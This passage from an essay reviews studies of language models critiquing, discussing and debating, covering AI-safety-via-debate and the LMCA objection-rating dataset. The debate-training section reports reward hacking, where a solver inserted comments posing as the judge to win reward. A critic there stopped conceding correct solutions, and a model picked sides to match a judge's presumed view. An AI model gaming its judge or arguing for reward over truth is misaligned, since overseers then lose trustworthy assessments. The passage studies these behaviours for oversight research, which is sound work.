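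The records of which models changed their answers are more informative. A model that started in a correct majority almost always stayed correct. When a model shared a wrong answer with the majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recovered in only 3.6%. Groups that began with no clear majority for members to join also tended to end up more accurate, after the researchers controlled for other factors such as the members' opening accuracy.

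The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek R1, to rate the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, and most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. This suggests that the arguments mattered, but DeepSeek may have worked out the solution itself and rated arguments higher if they led to it, which would produce the same pattern.

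Discussion therefore seems most promising when the models begin with different answers, at least one of them can find the mistake, and the others can check its reasoning. Laughlin and Ellis described similar requirements for human groups. Philosophical discussion sometimes meets them, as when one model shows another that its definition of justice contradicts something it said about the lent weapon. But as with Socrates' refutations, the models still have to decide which claim to give up, and knights and knaves puzzles don't show how to make that choice.

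### What happens on questions of opinion?

Qian studied discussion among much newer models on questions with no answer key. The 50 questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, came from international opinion surveys. In groups of two or three, each model chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it. The models then replied to one another, and with each reply a model reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current view of the question.

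Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others used three different GPT-5.6 models. A mixed group combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other companies. For each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to test the other's position and agree only for a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone.

The tone strongly affected what the models wrote. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Without any instruction on tone, the figure was 64.7% to 92.4%, so the models were mostly agreeable by default. An outside model that read the replies without seeing the labels gave the same rating in more than 80% of cases, which suggests that the text changed as well as the labels.

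Yet the models seldom changed their answers. Qian found that a model's first and last choices were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Mixing models from different companies made them disagree more openly but didn't make them change their answers more often. Under hostile instructions, pairs from the mixed group leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for pairs of Terra copies.

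In a further test, Qian privately told one model to argue against the message it had received. The other model, which didn't know about the instruction, argued back, and the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the other model changed its chosen option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussion.

A model can keep its answer for several reasons. Many of these models probably agreed from the start, especially when they were copies of one another, so they had little reason to switch. The options were also coarse. In a discussion of the university question, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that education matters more for boys. Terra then objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its defence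 but kept its answer. In a seminar this would be progress, since the thesis survived and the argument for it improved, but a count of changed options would not show it.

Qian looked for smaller changes in opinion by asking two of the models how much they still agreed with their earlier paragraph, once after reading the other model's argument and once after reading neutral filler of about the same length. After an objection, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's hardly ever changed. The filler didn't have this effect on Qwen, so the drop was a response to the message, but a model might lower its rating after any objection, good or bad.

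### Surrender, stubbornness and reasons

The older models in Wynn and colleagues' experiments gave up too many right answers, and the newer ones in Qian's study hardly changed. We can't conclude that newer models are less likely to change their answers, because the studies differed in other ways, any of which could matter. Wynn and colleagues asked factual questions and told the models to use the others' reasoning as advice for an updated answer, while Qian asked for opinions and had the models reply to one message at a time.

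More importantly, the number of times a model changes its mind doesn't tell us whether it responds to reasons. A model that gives way to every objection will accept the good ones, and a model that never gives way will resist the bad ones, but neither is weighing what it hears. A better measure is

(share of good objections after which it revises) − (share of bad objections after which it revises).

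The difference between how often a model revises its answer after good objections and how often it does so after bad ones is zero if the model always revises (100% − 100%), never revises (0% − 0%), or revises after a random 5% of objections (5% − 5%). If only 5% of objections were good, a model that revised after all of those and no others would have the same overall rate of change as the random one, but its difference would be 100 percentage points.

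Qian did not try to measure whether the discussions improved the answers, so we can't tell whether these models were right to keep their views. A model might have kept a good view against a poor objection, or ignored a strong one. When a model strongly agreed with an objection, it usually switched its view, in every recorded case for the GPT groups and 55% of the time in the mixed group. There were only about 55 such cases in all, and someone would have to assess the objections to know whether these were the ones that should have changed a model's view.

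Researchers can use an answer key to judge objections about a logic puzzle. For a conceptual question, they would need people who can agree on whether an objection is good without first agreeing on the conclusion. They would also need to separate the effect of the argument from that of being outnumbered. Hao and colleagues (2026), whose design Qian describes, separated the two by comparing models that reconsidered alone, saw only the others' positions, or also read their reasoning.

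Qian suspects that the models had too little new information to exchange. In one of the few discussions where a model switched its answer, the other model had supplied the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the first had missed. This may rarely happen when the models have the same prompt and similar knowledge, so Qian suggests giving them different information or tools. The suggestion fits Longino's view that criticism depends on people who don't share the same assumptions, but Qian's study didn't test it. Different documents could supply a fact that one model lacks, but they might help less in a dispute about free will, where both sides usually know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them.

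## Does debate before a judge favour the correct side?

In the discussions Qian studied, the models had little reason to look for faults in one another's answers. Judged debate gives them a reason to, because a debater wins by showing that the other side is wrong. But a debater can also win by misleading the judge, so the method works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

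### How the game is meant to work

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model by having it debate a copy of itself many times and rewarding it for each win. If lies are easy to refute, false statements will usually lose the debate, and the model should learn not to make them. After training, people could ask the model a question and take its opening answer without holding a debate.

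The judge doesn't need to know as much as the debaters. In the example of the holiday in Alaska or Bali, the debater for Alaska can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the debater for Bali can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to assess the claim about the express service instead of comparing every destination. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate most of the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

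Some questions break down neatly in this way, such as how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. Suppose a debater answers 170, when the true number is 168. The opponent asks for separate totals for the numbers up to 500 and the numbers above 500. These have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one to split again. After about ten halvings, the debaters disagree about a single number, such as 713. The judge can then check that 713 equals 23 × 31, so it isn't prime, and reject the answer of 170 without counting all the primes.

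Irving and colleagues prove a more general result about a judge that can only make quick checks. With one adviser, the judge can answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, like the SAT puzzles that models were good at correcting. With two perfect debaters, it can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, such as who would win a board game with a limited number of moves. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the one the judge can handle with a single adviser. But the proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how well people would judge real debates.

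"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the whole image, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise.

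This result is another reason to hold debaters to their answers, since a liar who can keep changing the story is harder to catch. In a seminar, nobody's verdict decides the matter, so a speaker can admit to being unsure and come back to the question later.

Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle, and they want judges to reward this when the argument is good. In most later experiments, researchers removed that option by choosing one right and one wrong answer and assigning a debater to each.

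### Debaters who know more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, and what the debaters wrote or quoted. The website marked genuine quotations, so a debater could mislead the judge about the meaning of a passage but couldn't invent one.

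The judge decided when to stop and gave each answer a probability. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability of the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for length, a judge who gave the correct answer 90% scored −0.15, and one who gave it 10% scored −3.32. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real doubts and stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

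Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human ratings, where the model may learn to sound right to people who can't check its answers. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates, and the debates were about a third shorter.

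In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilful debater should do less often. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilful consultant might do more often. This suggests that the advantage of debate should grow as the experts improve. But the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

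Khan and colleagues (2024) later had better results with models as debaters, again using a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges of these debates reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried debates without a hidden text. In those, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer the question directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

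When a text is hidden from the judge, the honest debater can quote it as evidence. If the dishonest debater claims that a character died in chapter two, the honest one can quote that character speaking in chapter three. When philosophers debate free will, neither side has such a passage to quote, because both sides and most of the audience know the same facts. The mixed results from debates without a hidden text are therefore a better guide to philosophy than the 84% and 88% results.

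### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge a philosophical debate often already have a view on the question. Rahman and colleagues studied judges like this using factual claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o, with access to sources, played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The researchers compared the judges' answers with labels based on scientific articles.

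| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Consultancy also helped the sceptics, and their accuracy was less than five points higher with debate than with consultancy. The *p*-value for that difference was 0.2, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Among the judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy was 15 points higher with debate, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The study is stronger evidence that hearing only one side is risky than that debate is enough to find the truth.

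The consultancies also provide some evidence that the truth is easier to defend, even with nobody there to expose the lies. When a consultant with the right answer faced a judge who had started with the wrong one, the judge ended up right 74.7% of the time. When a consultant with the wrong answer faced a judge who had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong 50.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the claims that judges got wrong at first may have differed from the ones they got right.

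### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of about 100 words each and no hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, including plain debate, consultancy and group discussion. In each version, about half the people started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. This made the false statement look more plausible to them.

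People who read a debate were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (*p* = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The gain from debate is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Because the group started below 50%, its score would also have risen if the debate had only made people drop a false belief and guess. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and the two groups' final scores were close enough that the difference could be chance.

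Better evidence that people learned something comes from another version, in which they read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, before any discussion. The 63.0% is better than guessing, but the rise was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues allowed for the number of tests they had run. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. Combining people's separate judgements in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

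In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is so close to the 57.6% in the plain debates. But this result was not significantly better than chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction), and the groups were too small to rule out a difference of 13 points or more in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't establish this kind of transfer, which we would want in philosophy, where someone who learns why one definition of justice fails should be better at testing the next.

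The researchers also gave the debates to language models. The table shows results for six models they hadn't told to hold any particular belief.

| Model acting as judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
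| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Debate improved GPT-5.2's performance but made Gemma, a small model, much worse. The other changes after debate, including Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall, could be due to chance. Sonnet's eight-point fall after consultancy was statistically significant.

The models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had less to gain from a debate than the people did. If a judge already has the right answer, debate can't improve it but can change it to a wrong one, as can self-critique. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and suggest that it works best when the debaters are somewhat, but not vastly, more capable than the judge. That would fit the results for Sonnet, which may be too similar to the debaters, and Gemma, which may be too weak to follow them. It fits the results for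 people less well, since they presumably knew the least compared with the debaters and still benefited.

### When a judge is outnumbered

A panel might do better than a single unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three or seven models. They told some judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and the others to hold the false one, so that one side had a majority of one. The judges read the debate, discussed it and then gave final answers. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, the judges came from a pool of five different models and had different assigned personal backgrounds.

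The next table shows how often judges changed their answer during the discussion if they were in the minority after reading the debate.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

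Outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in uniform panels. The reverse was true in diverse panels, but the effect of diversity was statistically clear only with seven judges. The accuracy of those panels also rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion.

Carro and colleagues say the results for uniform panels may challenge the assumption that lies are harder to defend. They also mention another possible explanation, that the judges with false beliefs followed their instructions more rigidly. A model has to disregard correct information to play a judge who denies that supersonic aircraft existed, and it may disregard the other panel members' arguments in the same way. The results for diverse panels fit Longino's view that criticism works better among people with different assumptions. But the members of these panels differed in both their models and their invented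 backgrounds, so we can't tell which made the difference.

In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges switched. A seminar does not require consensus, so a participant who is alone in noticing a real mistake does not have to give way.

### What happens when models train by debating?

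The model debaters in these studies were prompted to argue, whereas Irving and colleagues' claim is about what models learn from being rewarded for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that claim on hard mathematical problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the score is supposed to encourage. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the scores come from another model, the judge. This makes reward hacking more likely because the model being trained can learn which mistakes the judge overlooks.

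A model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answers were right. In ordinary training, the judge read only the solution. In debate training, the same model that wrote the solutions also played a critic, and the judge read the critique before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, and only a third kind of training used it to reward correct answers.

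In ordinary training, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It learned to add comments posing as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic present, the solver didn't develop this habit, and its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

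Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that was the easier way to win. This supports Irving and colleagues' assumption, at least for mathematics and in this fairly mild test.

The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. Under one version of its prompt, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding gave the reward to the solver. In a seminar, someone who can't find a fault can say so, and this helps everyone else see which arguments are good. Chalmers asks for that kind of fairness in his guidelines, but in this experiment an instruction to be fair had no lasting effect when the critic was rewarded for winning. In early trials the critic also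 won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so a bad argument for the right number could win. In philosophy, we usually want to assess the argument. Kenton and colleagues also warn that without an objective answer, a model judge may be much worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

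### Judged debates on moral questions

Irving and colleagues thought people could easily doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, even if it works for telling a cat from a dog. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has since reported on debates among three models on 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Some of these debates ended in consensus, so they are closer to a discussion among models than to a contest before a judge.

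In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate one another before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. The debates used only the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's answer.

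All four models won more often when they argued for the side they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, where "lying" means defending something one doesn't believe. The result also resembles Mill's view that people who hold an opinion make the best case for it.

A simpler explanation is that the judge favoured the side it already agreed with. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. One side could usually have had the better arguments, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's own opinions played a large part. Because models have similar training, the debaters and the judge probably agreed about many of these questions, so a debater defending its own belief would often be defending the judge's as well. Unlike in their 2026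 experiment, the researchers didn't ask the judge for its opinion before each debate, so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed.

In some tests, the researchers also let a model choose which side to defend. It argued against its own belief much more often when told that the judge held the opposite view than when told nothing about the judge. This is a problem for the original game, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both expect the judge to favour one answer, both may choose it, and neither will argue against it. Assigning sides prevents this, but one debater may then have to argue for an answer it does not believe.

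Speaking order also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings. Speaking last shouldn't be an advantage in a fair procedure, and researchers can detect this fault without knowing the answer to the moral question.

Even with an unbiased judge, a philosophical debate may not end at a point the judge can check. In the earlier argument against free will, an opponent can narrow the dispute to the premise that a choice determined by prior causes is not free, just as the opponent in the debate about primes narrowed it to one number. The judge can divide 713 by 23, but no similar calculation shows whether a determined choice can be free. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey thought it can. A judge who shares that view will probably reject the premise, and one who doesn't will probably accept it, so the debate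 will find the source of the disagreement but not settle it.

Debate is also limited because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements depend on combining different kinds of evidence. They suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this works when the combined evidence isn't simply the sum of its parts. Moulton similarly criticised philosophers for attacking single claims when the real choice is between whole systems of ideas. A debater who exposes one weak argument for utilitarianism may deserve to win the debate, but the judge has learned little about whether the rival theories are better.

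Debate could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether a word changes meaning partway through an argument. A debater can point to the exact step, and the judge can examine it without taking a side on free will. Irving and colleagues also suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease case, worded once as lives saved and once as deaths, would be a good test. If debaters pointed out that the options were the same in both versions, and judges then gave the same answer to both, the debate would have corrected an inconsistency, regardless of which programme is right.

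## Can models tell a good philosophical objection from a bad one?

Self-critique, discussion and judged debate all depend on assessing objections. A model revising its own draft has to decide whether a criticism warrants a change, a model in a discussion has to decide whether to concede, and a judge has to decide whether a reply answers the objection. If they can't tell good objections from bad ones, a longer exchange only gives them more chances to make mistakes.

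Philosophy has no answer key, so checking which conclusions a model accepts can't show how well it judges objections. Cooper and colleagues instead had experts rate objections and compared the models' ratings with theirs. Each item in their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a text defending a position with an objection to that text. The experts rate how much the objection damages the text, not whether the text's conclusion is true.

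The 2025 version had 951 rated objections to 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the objections. The researchers chose many of these because their best automatic judges disagreed about them or gave them high ratings, which were sometimes wrong. An expert usually needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate an objection to a short text.

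### What the experts rate

An objection can be good in one way and bad in another. The objection to utilitarianism about infinite amounts of well-being is hard to answer, but it concerns a remote case. The trolley problem raises a more central difficulty, but only for people who share the intuition that pushing a man in front of the trolley is wrong. Cooper and colleagues therefore give each objection seven ratings, each from 0 to 1.

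| Rating | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The objection completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the objection is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell what the objection is arguing |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the objection contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The objection makes one point, not several independent ones |
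| Overall | The objection refutes the position and has no other serious fault |

Centrality and strength are meant as proportions. Suppose a text argues that A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for C, so C has a 75% chance. If A is false, the chance of C falls by a third, to 50%, so an objection to A alone has a centrality of one third. If the objection halves the chance of A, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives one sixth, and the chance of C does fall by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

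Raters often can't tell whether an objection is central but weak or strong but marginal. For example, a critic might show that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a test that doesn't matter much. The objection is central but weak if its target is approval voting as a whole, and strong but marginal if its target is only the claim that approval voting passes the test. The product of centrality and strength is low either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters on the product and ignore the separate scores.

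Correctness is separate from both, because an objection can be entirely true without weakening the position it targets. "Most philosophers reject dualism" gets a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, because it gives no reason to think dualism is false. Adding a bad example to a sound objection lowers its correctness score but usually not its strength score.

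Some of the instructions are philosophically contentious. For instance, raters should lower an objection's strength score if the defender could escape it with a small and obvious change. Socrates' case of the borrowed weapon might then lose marks, because Cephalus could add an exception for dangerous property. Someone who thinks a definition must fit every case would object to this deduction, while someone who thinks definitions in ethics hold only for the most part might want a larger one. Raters need a shared rule to give comparable scores, but a model that matches their scores has partly learned to follow that rule.

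### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. One text in the dataset claims to refute them with this argument, whose characters come from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

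The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the text, both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

One objection in the dataset mistakenly claims that the argument has a moral premise because premise 1 contains an "ought". Premise 1 reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it is true even if she is wrong about Bertie. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

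Another objection is that premise 2 already has moral content, so the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Someone who denies that there are any moral obligations, but accepts that Aunt Dahlia has this belief about Bertie, has to reject premise 2.

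All three experts who rated the objection gave it full marks for strength, though a stubborn defender could reply that premise 2 alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, since Aunt Dahlia might have had no moral beliefs. The table compares the experts' ratings with those Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, gave the first objection.

| Rating | Objection to premise 1: experts | Objection to premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Objection to premise 2: experts |
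|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4's judgments matched the experts' on everything except whether the objection was right. Its written reasoning included the observation that premise 1 describes a belief, but also the claims that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this is a well-known fallacy. The mistake may have arisen because the objection sounds like the standard reply to attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is", many of which do hide a moral claim in a premise.

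This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, and its ratings were usually much closer to the experts'. But Cooper and colleagues find the mistake typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put examples of rated objections in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some mistakes of this kind.

### Do the experts agree with one another?

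The experts were almost unanimous about Aunt Dahlia, where the dispute is about what a sentence commits a person to. To find out how much they agreed in general, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 objections to 19 positions. One more person rated the first 43, and another the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told not to change a rating merely because other people disagreed with it.

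The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings. The difference in the overall rating accounts for half of the distance, the product of centrality and strength for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. For example, Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, gave the objection to premise 1 an overall rating of 0, a strength of 0 and a correctness of 0. Opus 4's distance from her was

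0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

The experts' ratings moved closer together after the discussion. Their first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the average of everyone's final ratings, and their ratings after the discussion were 0.058 to 0.069 away.

This shows that the experts agreed more, but they could have agreed on the wrong ratings. Suppose an objection deserves 0.2, one expert gives it 0.2, and three others give it 0.6. If the first expert gives in, everyone's final rating is 0.6 and all the distances fall to zero, even though the only expert who was right is now wrong. That expert's first rating also looks the least accurate when compared with the final ratings.

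The comparison also makes each expert look closer to the group than they are, because the average includes their own rating. If one of four experts gives an objection 0.8 and the other three give it 0.4, the average is 0.5. The first expert's rating is 0.3 from that average but 0.4 from the other experts' ratings. The instruction to change ratings only for good reasons should have reduced conformity, but people can't always tell why an argument has started to look better to them. The four people who rated the whole set also built the dataset together, so they may share assumptions that discussion among them would not expose.

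Emery Cooper's ratings suggest that discussion may not have been the main cause of the improvement. Before she saw another person's ratings, she rechecked nearly all of her own, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The experts all finished between 0.058 and 0.069, so most of her improvement had come by then. This is some evidence against Mercier and Sperber's view that people are poor at finding faults in their own reasoning. But she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the instructions, so some of the change may have come from applying the new ones. She could also see ratings from the best models, though she felt that they helped much less than the rechecking did. With one person and such a small sample, we can't say how much discussion usually adds.

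Particular cases provide better evidence for discussion. Many large disagreements arose because people read a text differently or wanted different amounts of detail from an objection. After the meetings, nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, the experts largely agreed on the strength of an objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

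### Disagreements that survived

Three large disagreements remained at the end. In one, the experts had read a text differently and still found one another's readings implausible. A seminar speaker could have told them what he meant, so in this respect objections may be harder to assess in a written test than in conversation.

Another objection was to a text claiming that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, and neither has ever been able to do anything about it, so it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. The experts' overall ratings of this objection ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

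Someone who holds the original view can answer that the government wronged only the second person, and that the word "unfree" should mark this difference. How strong the objection seems depends on whether one already thinks of freedom that way. Almost everyone agrees that a madman shouldn't get his weapon back, so that counterexample persuades nearly any audience, but many philosophical examples lack such wide agreement. Without it, the rating of an argument depends on much the same beliefs as the verdict on its conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of cases changes philosophers' judgements, which is another reason to treat ratings of such examples with care.

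The last disagreement was about what a text already takes into account. The text proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households and compensating them if necessary. The objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. One expert scored it 0.13 overall and another 0.70. Anyone who proposes to move people by force presumably knows that this limits their choices, so the objection may add nothing new. But the text never explains why equality should outweigh choice, and a critic can fairly ask for an explanation.

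Objections with well-known replies raise a similar difficulty. One text argues that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally like deafening a newborn baby. An objector can answer that the embryo would otherwise never have become a person, so the choice harms nobody. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have strong arguments against the principle behind it, that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. An expert will rate the objection highly unless they think ahead to these replies. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance an objection's initial appeal against the replies to it, but didn't always agree on the right balance.

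They found that such differences over interpretation and background caused far more trouble than differences over conclusions, though they acknowledge that other raters might have had other problems. Their test supports the claim that people can agree more when assessing arguments than when assessing conclusions, at least if they are used to working together.

### How close do models come?

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues ranked models by how closely their ordering of objections matched Emery Cooper's. For each pair of objections to the same text, a model lost nothing if it agreed with her about which was better. If it disagreed, it lost the difference between her overall ratings of the two, and for a tie it lost half that. A model that reversed the two Aunt Dahlia objections, which she rated 0 and 1, would lose 1 point, but a model that reversed two objections rated 0.43 and 0.45 would lose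 only 0.02.

GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.146 for GPT-4o. Random ordering had a loss of 0.173, and the weakest models did no better than that. Since random ordering gets half of the pairs wrong, reversing every pair would give a loss of about 0.346. GPT-5's loss was about 23% of that maximum.

Extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. But the models also worked step by step in the ordinary condition, so the comparison shows only that longer reasoning didn't help.

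A model revising its own draft needs to do more than rank objections. It has to judge whether an objection is good enough to act on, since even the highest-ranked one may be bad. The models of 2025 were much worse at this than at ranking. The overall ratings in the dataset averaged a little over 0.3, and only a few of the leading models predicted the experts' ratings with a lower squared error than a program that always answered with that average. Squared error penalizes extreme ratings heavily, so a model could do badly on this measure and still be good at comparing objections.

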